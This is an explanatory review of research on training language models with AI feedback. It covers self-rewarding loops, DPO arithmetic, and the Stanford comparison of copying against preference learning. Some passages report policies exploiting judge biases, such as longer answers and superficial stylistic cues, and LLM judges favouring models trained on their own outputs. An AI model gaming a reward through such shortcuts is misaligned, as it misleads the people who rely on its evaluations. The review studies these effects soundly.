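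Researchers have proposed several defenses. *Rubric Dropout* leaves out a random part of the rubric at each step, so that the policy doesn't keep training against the same list. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs the rubric's defects before training begins. *Judging the Judges* (2026) uses several judges at once, which multiplies the number of labeler calls, and makes their disagreement part of the reward signal. Using several judges does not protect against a bias they all share, and Mahmoud and colleagues could not rule out shared biases even in their panel of three models from different companies.

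## Can a model improve from the judgments of a labeler no larger than itself?

In Google's main experiments, the labeler was much larger than the policy, so the policy could have benefited from the labeler's greater ability. Lee and colleagues tested whether the policy could improve without that advantage by using same-size RLAIF, in which PaLM 2 XS labeled summaries for a policy of its own size.

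| | Large labeler (PaLM 2 L) | Same-size labeler (PaLM 2 XS) |
|---|---|---|
| Labeler agreement | 78.0% | 62.7% |
| Reward model accuracy | 74.2% | 66.4% |
| Policy's win rate against SFT | 71% | 68% |
| Length-corrected win rate | 59% | 59% |

The same-size labeler disagreed with annotators on 37% of pairs, compared with 22% for the large labeler, but the policy trained on its labels did almost as well. The 3-point difference in win rate is not statistically significant (p = 0.07), and it disappears after correcting for length. If length influenced raters equally in both cases, the summaries from the same-size labeler's policy were about 18% longer than the SFT model's, compared with 24% for the large labeler's policy.

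This doesn't show that the two labelers were equally good, because raters never compared the two policies directly. Win rates against the SFT model can understate differences between policies, as they did when Google compared policies trained on labels from different prompts.

### Which of Google's runs is self-improvement?

Lee and colleagues don't count same-size RLAIF as strict self-improvement, because the labeler and the starting policy were different versions of PaLM 2 XS. The labeler had gone through instruction tuning, while the policy had trained on Reddit summaries. The labels could therefore pass on something that only the labeler had learned.

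In the direct scoring run on helpful dialogue, the labeler and the starting policy were the same saved version of the model. Raters preferred the trained policy to the starting policy 66% of the time, which Lee and colleagues call a strict example of self-improvement.

The paper doesn't give a length-corrected figure for this result. On the same task, correcting for length lowered the win rates of standard RLAIF and RLHF by only 2 or 3 points, so most of the 66% would probably remain, unless direct scoring made the replies much longer.

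The abstract also goes slightly too far in claiming that RLAIF can beat the SFT model even when the labeler is the same checkpoint as the starting policy. The only evidence is this direct scoring run, and Google never trained a reward model on labels from that checkpoint. The run may also have had some outside help, since an off-the-shelf language model and the researchers took part in choosing the final version of each policy. Still, no stronger model supplied the rewards, which is relevant to the Stanford criticism.

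### How can a model learn anything from itself?

Training a model on its own output can't add information it doesn't already have. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, propose that self-training brings out knowledge the model has but doesn't use when it writes. Judging an answer may be easier than writing one, much as checking a crossword is easier than solving it. They call this "sharpening" because it moves probability towards the answers the model rates highest.

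The policy that would maximize Google's training objective shows how this works:

$$\pi^*(y|x) \;\propto\; \pi^{SFT}(y|x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{1-\beta}{\beta}\,r(x,y)\right)$$

With Google's β of 0.05, the multiplier on the reward $r$ is 19. If one answer gets 0.1 more reward than another, the odds that the policy writes it rather than the other rise by a factor of $e^{1.9}$, or about 6.7. On the scale Google used for direct scores, 0.1 is less than half a point out of ten. Real training stops well short of the optimum this formula describes, and Google may have used a different β for direct scoring. But the formula shows how a weak judge can be enough if it slightly but consistently favors better answers, although a slight preference for longer answers grows in the same way.

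Sharpening worked in experiments on reasoning tasks. Huang and colleagues had each of seven models write 50 answers to each question and keep the one it gave the highest probability. This often beat the usual method of picking the most probable token at each step. Fine-tuning some of the models on the kept answers also improved them, without any outside feedback.

How many answers a model has to sample depends on how often it already writes its best one. Huang and colleagues measure this with a coverage coefficient:

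$$C = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi(y^*(x)\,|\,x)}\right]$$

$y^*(x)$ is the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability for input $x$, and $C$ measures how rarely the model writes that answer. $C$ is 20 if the model writes it once in 20 tries on every input, and 1,000 if it writes it once in 1,000 tries. In the worst case, the number of samples needed grows in proportion to $C$. Self-training of this kind therefore makes a model more reliable at what it can already do some of the time.

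Google's results are consistent with this explanation but don't test it directly. The same-checkpoint run is the strongest evidence among them, because the labeler had no training that the policy lacked. A direct test would have PaLM 2 XS pick the best of several of its own answers, and then ask people whether they preferred its pick to a random one.

The rating prompt could also have supplied some of the information. For summaries, it contained a human-written definition of a good summary, which the SFT model had never seen. Google tested different prompts only on the large labeler, so nobody knows how much the definition helped XS. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) found in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* that the wording of a prompt can matter a great deal. A version of Llama 2 70B ranked answers as people did 65.1% of the time with a prompt that awarded points for five criteria, but only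 26.6% of the time with one that described five levels of quality. The second figure is probably so low because tied scores counted as errors. The prompt is a weaker explanation for Google's dialogue run, where Google asked the labeler only for a score for helpfulness and honesty.

Averaging helps too. A reward model averages over many different pairs, which is probably why the one trained on XS labels was more accurate than XS itself. Averaging repeated votes on the same pair is less useful because a model's errors on that pair are usually related. If XS's errors were independent, a majority of 11 votes would be right 81% of the time instead of 62.7%. Google found that averaging 16 lines of reasoning made even its large labeler less accurate.

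Length is the only contributor to the improvement that Google measured. After correcting for length, same-size RLAIF's lead over an even split falls from 18 points to 9, so about half of the improvement may come from writing longer summaries.

### What happens when the improved model becomes the labeler?

Google kept the same labeler throughout training, so its results can't show whether a model would keep improving if each improved version took over the judging. Yuan and colleagues, at Meta and New York University, tried this with Llama 2 70B. They first fine-tuned it on 3,200 examples written by people and 1,630 examples of how to score an answer. In each round, the model wrote four answers to each new prompt and gave each one three scores out of 5. The researchers paired the highest- and lowest-scoring answers and trained the model on the pairs with DPO. The new model then wrote and scored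 the answers for the next round.

To measure progress, they used AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark on which GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with GPT-4 Turbo's.

| Llama 2 70B | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | Agreement with human rankings | Average answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before self-labeling | 9.9% | 78.7% | 1,092 |
| After one round | 15.4% | 80.4% | 1,552 |
| After two rounds | 20.4% | 81.7% | 2,552 |

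The model got better at both answering and judging, but its answers also more than doubled in length. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that length may explain part of the gain, and they report no length-corrected win rate. In their own blind comparison of answers to 50 prompts, later versions of the model had a larger lead over a model fine-tuned only on the human-written examples. That supports GPT-4's verdicts, but people can favor long answers too.

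Scores on several standard tests fell slightly between the first and last versions. Accuracy dropped from 60.3% to 57.7% on grade-school math and from 35.5% to 31.9% on a set of factual questions. Yuan and colleagues describe performance on these tests as roughly unchanged, and suggest that their training prompts had little to do with the skills tested.

Most of the model's improvement as a judge came from scoring examples that the researchers had filtered to match human rankings. Before training on these examples, it agreed with human rankings 65.1% of the time. The examples raised this to 78.7%, and two rounds of self-labeling added only 3 points. The test set probably had 500 to 600 pairs, so 3 points is fewer than 20 pairs. Llama 2-Chat, which had learned from human feedback, wrote the new prompts, and Anthropic's Claude 2 helped decide when to stop training. *Process-based Self-Rewarding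 Language Models* (2025), which applies the method to step-by-step reasoning, also starts with selected examples of judging.

### Do the gains last?

In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), the gains had begun to level off by the fourth round. Researchers at Meta, the University of California, Berkeley, and New York University started with Llama 3 8B Instruct, fine-tuned on the scoring examples. To control answer length, they chose the shortest of the answers with similar scores as the preferred one and the longest as the rejected one. To try to improve the judge, they also had the model compare pairs of its own judgments and train on the ones it considered better, a method called meta-rewarding.

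Both benchmarks in the table use a GPT-4 model as the judge, and Arena-Hard has harder questions. The AlpacaEval 2 figures are length-corrected.

| | Self-rewarding, AlpacaEval 2 | Self-rewarding, Arena-Hard | Meta-rewarding, AlpacaEval 2 | Meta-rewarding, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 25.5% | 24.2% | 25.5% | 24.2% |
| Round 1 | 26.9% | 23.2% | 27.9% | 25.1% |
| Round 2 | 30.4% | 26.3% | 32.7% | 27.4% |
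| Round 3 | 34.9% | 28.2% | 35.5% | 27.6% |
| Round 4 | 35.5% | 27.3% | 39.4% | 29.1% |

In the last round, plain self-rewarding gained less than a point on AlpacaEval 2 and lost about a point on Arena-Hard, where the margin of error is about 2 points. The average answer length barely changed, so length can't explain the improvement, as it could in the Llama 2 experiment.

These gains are surprising because the judge was so weak. The researchers tested it on 170 pairs of answers that GPT-4 had labeled, and in the four rounds of plain self-rewarding it agreed with GPT-4 on only 53–57% of them. With so few pairs, that is hard to distinguish from guessing. Agreement was higher, at 55–64%, when each pair consisted of the answers the judge itself rated best and worst out of seven. Training used this easier comparison, which may be one reason the policy improved. When the researchers instead used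 a separate reward model, Starling-RM-34B, to choose the pairs, the win rate after one round was 24.6%, compared with 27.9% for the model's own judgments. They suspect that Starling favored long answers.

Training the judge on its own judgments also made it worse in some ways. The model preferred the judgment that gave the higher score 63% of the time before this training and 98% after one round. After two rounds, the average score it gave had risen from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, which left little room to tell good answers from better ones. It agreed with human rankings more often at first, but the improvement faded in later rounds. The researchers trained the judge only in the first two rounds.

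*Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) reported an earlier decline. The length-corrected win rate fell in the third round, both for the paper's own method and for one that used a language model as the judge. The researchers suspected the cause was reusing the same prompts in every round. But plain self-rewarding still leveled off in the meta-rewarding experiment, which used new prompts each round, so fresh prompts may not be enough.

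Unreliable judgments are another likely cause. *CREAM* (2024) reports that models with about 7 billion parameters struggle to score answers accurately when prompted, and that their rankings change from one round to the next. Penalizing such changes during training helped, but the rankings were still right no more than 70% of the time. A model trained with DPO has a second, implicit set of preferences, measured by how much more probable training has made each answer. According to *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025), these preferences often conflict with the scores the model gives when asked. Training the model to make the two agree, and using only the answer pairs on which they did, produced a better model.

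### What does the theory predict?

Repeating the process can make up for a poor start, according to a proof by Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*. They use the same quantity as the coverage coefficient $C$, which is large when a model is unsure of its answers. A model that gives its first choice 90% probability at each of 50 tokens gives the whole answer a probability of only 0.5%, so its $C$ is about 194. A single round of training on $n$ examples can fail on a share of inputs of at least roughly

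$$\sqrt{\frac{C_0\,\log|\Pi|}{n}}$$

$C_0$ is the starting model's coefficient and $|\Pi|$ is the number of models that training could produce. This worst case applies to any method that uses only one round. With more rounds, the effect of the starting model shrinks exponentially, and the remaining error falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. The proof assumes that the model's confidence in its first choice never falls below some minimum, which rules out some ways repeated training could go wrong.

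The theory leaves out much of what limited the experiments, because Fu and colleagues use the model's own log-probability as the reward rather than a judgment of quality. They count training as successful on an input if the model gives its most probable answer a probability above 50%. A model that is confidently wrong about a fact already meets this standard, and more rounds would only make it more confident. In the Llama 2 experiment, self-labeling helped least with mathematics and logical reasoning, and Yuan and colleagues concluded that their method mainly helps a model make better use of what it already knows.

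## Does copying a stronger model's answers work as well as learning from its preferences?

In 2023, many developers of open models fine-tuned a pretrained model on answers written by OpenAI's GPT-3.5, then improved it with preference labels from the stronger GPT-4. The second step raised scores a great deal, and developers credited the feedback. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) suspected instead that the answers in the first step were too weak. GPT-4 could also write answers, and a model might gain as much by copying them.

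The team, from Stanford University and the Toyota Research Institute, published a first version in February 2024 and the final one at the NeurIPS conference that December. The final version replaces the term RLAIF with "learning from AI feedback", presumably because most of the experiments involve no reinforcement learning.

### Teacher, critic and evaluator

Strong language models had three roles in the study. The teacher wrote the example answers for SFT. The critic picked the better answer in each pair, as Google's AI labeler did. The evaluator judged the finished model. Sharma and colleagues tried GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1 as teachers, and GPT-4 and Claude as critics. The evaluator was always the same model as the critic and used the same prompt.

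People find it easier to compare two answers than to write a good one, which is much of the reason for asking them for preferences. The reverse may be true of language models, since Sharma and colleagues cite evidence that they often write better than they judge. They also argue that a label can cost more than an answer, because the critic has to read two answers to choose one. That was true at GPT-4's prices, when output tokens cost twice as much as input tokens. Reading two answers cost about as much as writing one, and the critic's instructions added to the cost. Where output tokens cost at least five times as much as input tokens, writing an answer costs more than labeling a pair.

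A preference label also carries far less information than a written answer, because it records one choice between two options, while the answer gives the student model up to a few hundred tokens to learn from.

### How direct preference optimization works

For most experiments, Sharma and colleagues used DPO, which can do without a separate reward model because a policy already implies a reward. If training maximizes a reward $r$ minus $\beta$ times the divergence from the SFT model, the best possible policy is again the SFT model reweighted by the reward, as it was for Google's objective:

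$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{\pi^{SFT}(y|x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities for input $x$ add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi^{SFT}(y|x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

An answer therefore has a high implied reward if the policy has become more likely to write it than the SFT model was. $Z(x)$ is hard to calculate, but it is the same for both answers to an input, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Putting the remaining gap into the usual reward model loss gives the DPO loss:

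$$L_{DPO} = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi^{SFT}(y_w|x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi^{SFT}(y_l|x)}\right)$$

Training starts with the policy equal to the SFT model, so both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69 for every pair. Sharma and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.05. If the policy becomes 1,000 times more likely to write the preferred answer and 1,000 times less likely to write the rejected one, the gap is 0.05 × 13.8, or 0.69. The policy's implied probability that the preferred answer is better is then 67%, and the loss falls to 0.41. For a 300-token answer, a 1,000-fold increase requires the probability of each token to rise by only 2.3% on average.

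DPO trains the policy only on answers already in the dataset. If both answers in a pair are bad, the policy learns which is less bad without trying a third.

### The experiment

The prompts came from ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users had shared. Sharma and colleagues kept about 46,000 single-turn exchanges, which already included GPT-3.5's answers, and collected answers to the same prompts from GPT-4 and Claude. They cut each prompt to at most 256 tokens, and the prompt and answer together to at most 512. Using the GPT models as teacher and critic gave four kinds of training run.

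| Run | Answers for SFT | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Weak teacher | GPT-3.5, all prompts | None |
| Weak teacher plus feedback | GPT-3.5, 10% of prompts | GPT-4 labels, other 90% |
| Strong teacher | GPT-4, all prompts | None |
| Strong teacher plus feedback | GPT-4, 10% of prompts | GPT-4 labels, other 90% |

Sharma and colleagues used only 10% of the prompts for SFT, to leave most for the feedback stage, which was the part under test. Llama 7B improved rapidly over the first tenth of the SFT data and barely at all after that.

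Each preference pair had one answer from the teacher and one from the student, the SFT model. Usually both answers come from the student, but Sharma and colleagues found that including the teacher's answer produced better policies, so they did this to get the best results they could from feedback.

They tested the models on the 805 instructions of AlpacaEval. The evaluator compares each answer with one by text-davinci-003, an instruction-tuned version of GPT-3. This earlier version of the benchmark uses a much weaker comparison model than AlpacaEval 2 and does not correct for answer length.

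### Copying matched or beat feedback

Feedback from GPT-4 or Claude raised the win rate of most models fine-tuned on GPT-3.5's answers by more than 10 points. The exception was Llama 7B with GPT-4's feedback, which gained much less. So the improvement developers had reported was real, at least by the evaluator's judgments.

But SFT on GPT-4's answers alone did as well or better for every base model tested, including Llama, Mistral, Mixtral, Yi and DeepSeek models. When GPT-4 was both teacher and critic, training on its feedback after SFT added little or nothing. The results with Claude were similar, and a Llama 7B trained on Claude's answers and then on its feedback did worse than one trained only on Claude's answers to all the prompts.

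With GPT-3.5 as teacher and GPT-4 as critic, Mistral 7B reached a win rate of 71.1%. Feedback contributed 14.4 points of that, so the SFT model must have started at about 57%. SFT on GPT-4's answers gained about 20 points, or perhaps 23 because the wording is ambiguous, for a win rate between 77% and 80%. If all these figures refer to the same starting model, copying GPT-4's answers beat learning from its feedback by 6 to 9 points. Each win rate has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

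SFT had the advantage of more tuning. Sharma and colleagues tried three learning rates for SFT but kept the learning rate and $\beta$ fixed for every DPO run. Better settings for DPO might have closed some of the gap.

The weak opponent also makes small differences between strong models hard to see. Two models that each beat text-davinci-003 on about 80% of instructions could still differ noticeably when compared directly, as Google's policies did. "Little or no benefit" on AlpacaEval is therefore compatible with a modest benefit that people would notice. Later developers have found that preference learning can improve on strong SFT. In *Olmo 3* (2025), for example, DPO helped, while further SFT on the same preferred answers did harm.

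### Does the base model or the data limit the gain?

Llama 7B responded poorly to feedback, perhaps because its own answers were too weak to make informative pairs, or perhaps because the model was bad at learning from preferences. To find out which, Sharma and colleagues swapped the datasets, training each SFT model on pairs that contained the other model's answers.

| Policy | Pairs with Llama 7B's answers | Pairs with Mistral 7B's answers |
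|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 45.0% | 47.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 68.5% | 71.1% |

Changing the data moved each policy's win rate by 2.6 points, about one standard error of the difference, while changing the policy moved it by more than 23 points. Sharma and colleagues concluded that the gain depends more on the base model than on whose answers are in the pairs. They suggest that some models' internal representations gain little from DPO, which amounts to training a model to separate preferred answers from rejected ones.

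The table shows only final scores, and Mistral had much of its lead before any feedback. But if its SFT model scored 57%, as estimated, Mistral gained almost 12 points from pairs with Llama's answers, so those pairs must have been at least somewhat informative. Two models are too few to show which property of a base model matters.

### Why would copying beat feedback?

The result is surprising because the evaluation should have favored learning from feedback. The critic used the same prompt to label the training pairs and judge the test answers, so DPO trained the policy towards almost exactly what the test measured, while SFT only trained it to imitate answers.

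Sharma and colleagues illustrate a possible reason with a bandit problem, a toy setting in which an agent picks one action, receives its reward and starts over. There are 100 actions, ranked by their true reward. The teacher usually picks actions around the 80th percentile and the student around the 40th. One policy copies 500,000 actions sampled from the teacher. For the other, the researchers sampled 500,000 pairs of actions from the student, labeled each pair by the true reward, fitted a reward function to the labels and calculated the best policy with the formula for $\pi^*$ above, at $\beta = 0.1$.

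The copying policy got a higher average reward, although its choices varied more. Feedback improved the student only a little, because the student almost never tried the good actions and so the labels gave almost no information about them.

A case with three possible answers makes the arithmetic visible. Say that their true rewards are 0, 0.1 and 0.2.

| | Worst answer (0) | Middle answer (0.1) | Best answer (0.2) | Average reward |
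|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 70% | 29% | 1% | 0.03 |
| Teacher | 10% | 20% | 70% | 0.16 |
| Student after feedback, β = 0.1 | 45% | 50% | 5% | 0.06 |
| Student after feedback, β = 0.02 | 0.3% | 16% | 83% | 0.18 |

At $\beta = 0.1$, feedback multiplies the odds of the best answer against the worst by $e^{2}$, or about 7.4, which is too little to make an answer common if the student writes it only 1% of the time. Feedback doubles the student's average reward, but copying the teacher gives a higher reward of 0.16. At $\beta = 0.02$, the multiplier is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, and the student outperforms the teacher, which doesn't always write the best answer either.

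A small $\beta$ isn't always best, because the learned reward also has to be right about answers the student seldom writes. In this example, 98% of pairs drawn from the student don't contain the best answer. If the learned reward wrongly gave the worst answer the same score as the best one, the student would pick the worst answer 98% of the time at $\beta = 0.02$, and its average reward would fall to 0.003. Copying avoids this risk because the teacher's answers are good on average, whether or not anyone can score them.

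Sharma and colleagues note that learning from preferences can also work better than copying. If the student sometimes writes better answers than the teacher typically does, feedback can train it to favor those answers, whereas copying trains it to imitate the teacher's full range of answers, including weak ones.

The bandit fits the comparison between training on GPT-4's answers and training on its feedback on weaker ones, because those preference pairs contained answers from GPT-3.5 and the student but none from GPT-4. It fits the other main result much less well. When GPT-4 was both teacher and critic, every pair contained one of its answers, yet feedback still did no better than copying. Poor exploration can't explain this, and the bandit doesn't describe that experiment because it draws both answers from the student.

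### Would reinforcement learning have done better?

DPO isn't the method Google or OpenAI used, so Sharma and colleagues also ran the full pipeline on Mistral 7B, with a reward model and proximal policy optimization (PPO). They started from the same SFT model, which had been trained on GPT-3.5's answers, and trained the reward model on the same pairs with GPT-4's labels. The reward model picked the answer GPT-4 preferred in 84% of 512 held-out pairs.

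| Training on Mistral 7B | Gain in win rate over the weak-teacher SFT model |
|---|---|
| PPO with GPT-4 feedback, best of five settings | 3.4 points |
| DPO with GPT-4 feedback | 14.4 points |
| SFT on GPT-4's answers | About 20 points |

This result is mostly evidence that the PPO run was too small, though Sharma and colleagues take it as confirmation that copying GPT-4 also beats feedback from GPT-4 under PPO. They had only enough computing power to train a small set of added parameters, a technique called LoRA, and tried five combinations of settings. The gains ranged from −0.9 to 3.4 points, which is hard to tell from noise with 805 test instructions. The best result came at the highest learning rate they tried, so a wider search might have found a better result. They acknowledge that PPO may have done worse than DPO because of their limited computing resources. In *Unpacking DPO and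 PPO* (2024), a study at the same conference, PPO beat DPO by up to 2.5% in mathematics and 1.2% in general domains.

The reward model's high accuracy may also be misleading. Every pair it was given compared a GPT-3.5 answer with a Mistral answer, so it could have scored well partly by telling their styles apart. But in PPO, it has to rank answers that all come from Mistral.

### Were the preference pairs really favorable to feedback?

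Pairing a teacher's answer with a student's gives the policy a good answer to move towards. But if the preferred answer nearly always comes from one model and the rejected one from the other, the policy can lower its loss by learning whatever distinguishes the two models, whether or not it makes an answer better.

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, put a number on the shortcut. Take any superficial feature $f$ that an answer either has or lacks, such as bullet points. Let $p_f(c)$ be the share of answers with the feature from the model whose answers are always preferred, and $p_f(r)$ the share from the model whose answers are always rejected. Someone who sees only that feature can guess which answer is preferred with an accuracy of

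$$Acc_f = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,\big|p_f(c) - p_f(r)\big|$$

If one model uses bullet points in 80% of its answers and the other in 30%, guessing from bullet points alone which model wrote which answer in a pair is right 75% of the time. This difference stays the same however many pairs the two models produce, so it helps to draw answers from many models, where each model's answers are sometimes preferred and sometimes rejected. Features that go along with quality across all models, such as length if stronger models write more, would still predict which answer is preferred.

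The formula also applies within each kind of prompt. Two models might use headings equally often overall, but one in mathematics and the other in creative writing. A policy that recognizes the kind of prompt can still exploit the difference.

Curci and colleagues took a dataset in which a language model had ranked answers from many models, and replaced the answers with those from a single pair of models, always marking the larger model's answer as preferred. OLMo 2 1B, for which the dataset was designed, gained an average of 4.8 points over four benchmarks when trained on the original data, but lost an average of 0.1 when trained on the single-pair data. Results were similar for six other models trained on answers from one pair of Qwen models. Three got worse, and the other three either stayed level or improved much less than they had with the original data.

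This doesn't transfer directly to the Stanford study, where a critic chose between the answers in each pair and could pick the student's. But when GPT-4 was both teacher and critic, it compared its own answers with those of much smaller models. If it nearly always chose its own, its labels showed little more than which model wrote each answer. That would explain better than the bandit does why feedback added nothing to copying.

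Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, tested pairs very similar to the Stanford ones, with GPT-4o's answers marked as preferred and the student's own as rejected. They used DPO to train models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. The training loss dropped to almost zero within the first few steps, and a simple linear classifier could separate preferred from rejected answers by a wide margin. On five tests of knowledge and common sense, these models did about as well as models trained on the student's own answers, ranked by a reward model. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 0.58 with both methods. But those tests are a poor measure of preference training, because hardly any of the seven datasets changed the scores.

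The results were different for safety. Wang and colleagues used prompts designed to get harmful answers and counted an attack as successful if GPT-4o gave the reply the worst of five harmfulness scores. Student models were least safe when trained with a stronger model's answers as the preferred ones, safer with answers pooled from several models, and safest with their own ranked answers. The Stanford study didn't measure safety, so its conclusion about copying a stronger model applies only to how well a model follows instructions.

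Sharma and colleagues compared their pairs with the usual kind, and theirs worked better on AlpacaEval. But a teacher's answer can help a policy and still leave it a shortcut. Sharma and colleagues intended their pairs to give feedback the most favorable conditions, though later evidence makes it doubtful that the pairs did so.

### Does GPT-4 favor its own students?

No person rated any answers in the Stanford study. In the central comparison, GPT-4 judged a model trained to copy its answers against one that had learned from GPT-4 only through its preference labels. Models easily pick up the style of the model they copy, so GPT-4 may have favored the copy partly because its answers resembled GPT-4's own.

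Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, measured this effect. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 answer the same 30,000 prompts, and fine-tuned copies of a pretrained model on each set of answers. Then they had all three teachers judge the students against one another. Let $w_{ij}$ be how often judge $j$ picks the student of teacher $i$. Their score for a pair of teachers simplifies to

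$$PLS = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{w_{ii}-w_{ij}}{w_{ii}+w_{ij}} + \frac{w_{jj}-w_{ji}}{w_{jj}+w_{ji}}\right)$$

The score is 0 if both judges give the students the same ratings, and positive if each judge rates its own student higher than the other judge does. For two equally good students, a score of 23.6% means each judge picks its own student about 62% of the time. The figures are averages over AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard.

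| Pair of teachers | Mistral 7B students | Qwen 2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The leakage depended heavily on how the student learned. In another experiment with GPT-4o and Gemini, Li and colleagues first fine-tuned the student on answers written by people, then trained it with DPO on preference labels from each model. The leakage score was 5.2%, compared with 23.6% for students that had copied the models' answers. Sharma and colleagues compared the same two methods, and the evaluator's bias favors copying, the method that won.

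That could account for the whole result, since copying beat feedback by only 6 to 9 points in Mistral's case. However, Li and colleagues' score doesn't convert into points on AlpacaEval, because their students competed with each other, while the Stanford models competed with text-davinci-003. The weak-teacher models may also have had some help, because GPT-3.5 is related to GPT-4. That help was probably small, since Li and colleagues found leakage of 2.8% when they used judges from an older generation of the same company's models.

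The last row of the table is more favorable to the Stanford result. Llama 3.3 rated GPT-4o's student about as highly as GPT-4o did. All the large scores involve Gemini, so the cause may be partly that Gemini's preferences differ from those of the other two models, and less that each judge favors its own student. Copying GPT-4 might well have come out just as far ahead with Llama as evaluator, but it might not have with Gemini.

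The judges don't seem to recognize their students, since they did about as well as guessing when asked whether a text came from a model they had trained. But a small classifier trained to identify which of the three teachers a student had copied was right 82% of the time, so the students' answers do contain traces of their teacher. Many of these traces are in the style and layout. When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers to remove style cues, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Removing the formatting instead lowered it to 9.8%. The bias was strongest on subjective questions such as writing and weakest on mathematics.

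*Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that smaller judges fine-tuned on GPT-4's data have a related bias, preferring GPT-4's answers regardless of quality. Replacing GPT-4 with one of these cheaper judges therefore wouldn't have made the Stanford evaluation independent.

Repeating the experiment with Claude as teacher, critic and evaluator doesn't remove the conflict of interest, because the same model still judges models trained on its own answers and labels. A simple fix would have been to have Claude judge the models trained on GPT-4's answers and labels, and GPT-4 judge those trained on Claude's. Human ratings of a few hundred answers would have been better still, since the central question is whether the model trained to copy answers is more useful to people.

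### How far does the claim reach?

In their abstract, Sharma and colleagues attribute the gains from feedback "virtually entirely" to the use of teachers that were weaker than the critics. In their discussion, they more cautiously make what they call a limited claim, that replacing people with AI in RLHF may be worse and less cost-effective than using the AI in some other way. They expect feedback to work if the pairs contain good enough answers and the labels are accurate, and they think it could help make models safer.

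They also warn against applying the result to human feedback, where the gains over SFT are well documented. They explain that people are better at judging answers than writing them. A person paid to write thousands of answers has little reason to write detailed ones and may not know enough to do so, but can still recognize a better answer. GPT-4, by contrast, writes good answers as easily as it judges them.

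Evidence is mixed on whether feedback helps only when the critic is stronger than the teacher. In *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (2024), policies trained on labels from OPT-125M (125 million parameters), OPT-1.3B and Llama 3 8B were nearly equal in quality. If the critic's strength were what mattered, Llama 3 8B's labels should have worked far better than OPT-125M's. The result fits better with the view that much of the gain comes from the student's own answers, which need only be ranked roughly.

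Copying also worked better in a quite different setting. *Better than Your Teacher* (2024) trained agents to carry out household tasks in a text-based simulation, with a teacher that corrected their actions. The starting agent completed 68.6% of tasks, an agent trained on the corrections with DPO completed 74.3%, and one trained to copy them with SFT completed 96.4%. The paper's explanation is that SFT treats the corrected action as better than any alternative, while DPO only learns that it is better than the one the agent took. Copying therefore works well when the teacher's correction really is the best action, as it often is in a task with a clear goal, and less well for an essay.

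The starting model also matters. *A Deep Dive into the Trade-Offs of Parameter-Efficient Preference Alignment Techniques* (2024) found that SFT helped pretrained models more and DPO helped instruction-tuned models more. Every model in the Stanford study began as a pretrained one, the kind that SFT helped more. *How to Leverage Demonstration Data in Alignment for Large Language Model?* (2024) cites the Stanford result and proposes a family of other imitation losses, which also learn from a teacher's answers without preference labels.

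Sharma and colleagues recommend that developers regenerate public SFT datasets whenever a stronger model appears. Otherwise the example answers still come from older models while the critics improve, and each new method that uses AI feedback looks better than it would against a current baseline.

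## Does the Stanford criticism apply to Google's results?

Google compared AI labels with human labels, while Sharma and colleagues at Stanford compared AI labels with training a model to imitate the AI's own answers. Neither group ran the other's comparison, so the Stanford results can't directly confirm or refute Google's. How far the criticism applies to Google's results depends on how similar the two study designs were.

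### How the designs differ

| | Google | Stanford |
|---|---|---|
| Model in training | PaLM 2 XS | Llama, Mistral, Mixtral, Yi and DeepSeek models |
| Source of the SFT answers | Reddit users for summaries; general instruction tuning for dialogue | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or Claude |
| AI labeler | PaLM 2 L, or XS in some runs | GPT-4 or Claude |
| Answer pairs | Existing pairs, mostly by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models | One answer from the teacher, one from the SFT model |
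| Training on the labels | Reward model, then REINFORCE | DPO, with one small check using PPO |
| Judges | People | The same model that wrote the labels |
| Policy trained on human labels | Yes | No |
| Policy that copies the strongest model | No | Yes |

In their introduction, Sharma and colleagues cite Google's study as an example of work that used a language model instead of human annotators for both supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and preference labeling. That is wrong for Google's summarization experiment, where the SFT model learned from summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts, and PaLM 2 L supplied only the labels. The author list in the Stanford bibliography matches the first version of Google's paper, which tested only summarization. The description fits Anthropic's earlier work better, because Anthropic fine-tuned its model on answers that a model had revised.

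The mistake doesn't weaken the criticism, because Reddit users probably wrote poor training examples. RLAIF's win rates against the Reddit users and against the SFT model imply that the SFT model would beat the Reddit users about 61% of the time, if the odds combine in the usual way for paired comparisons.

For dialogue, the picture is less clear, because Lee and colleagues don't say who wrote the examples in the baseline's instruction tuning.

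### Which claims does a weak baseline threaten?

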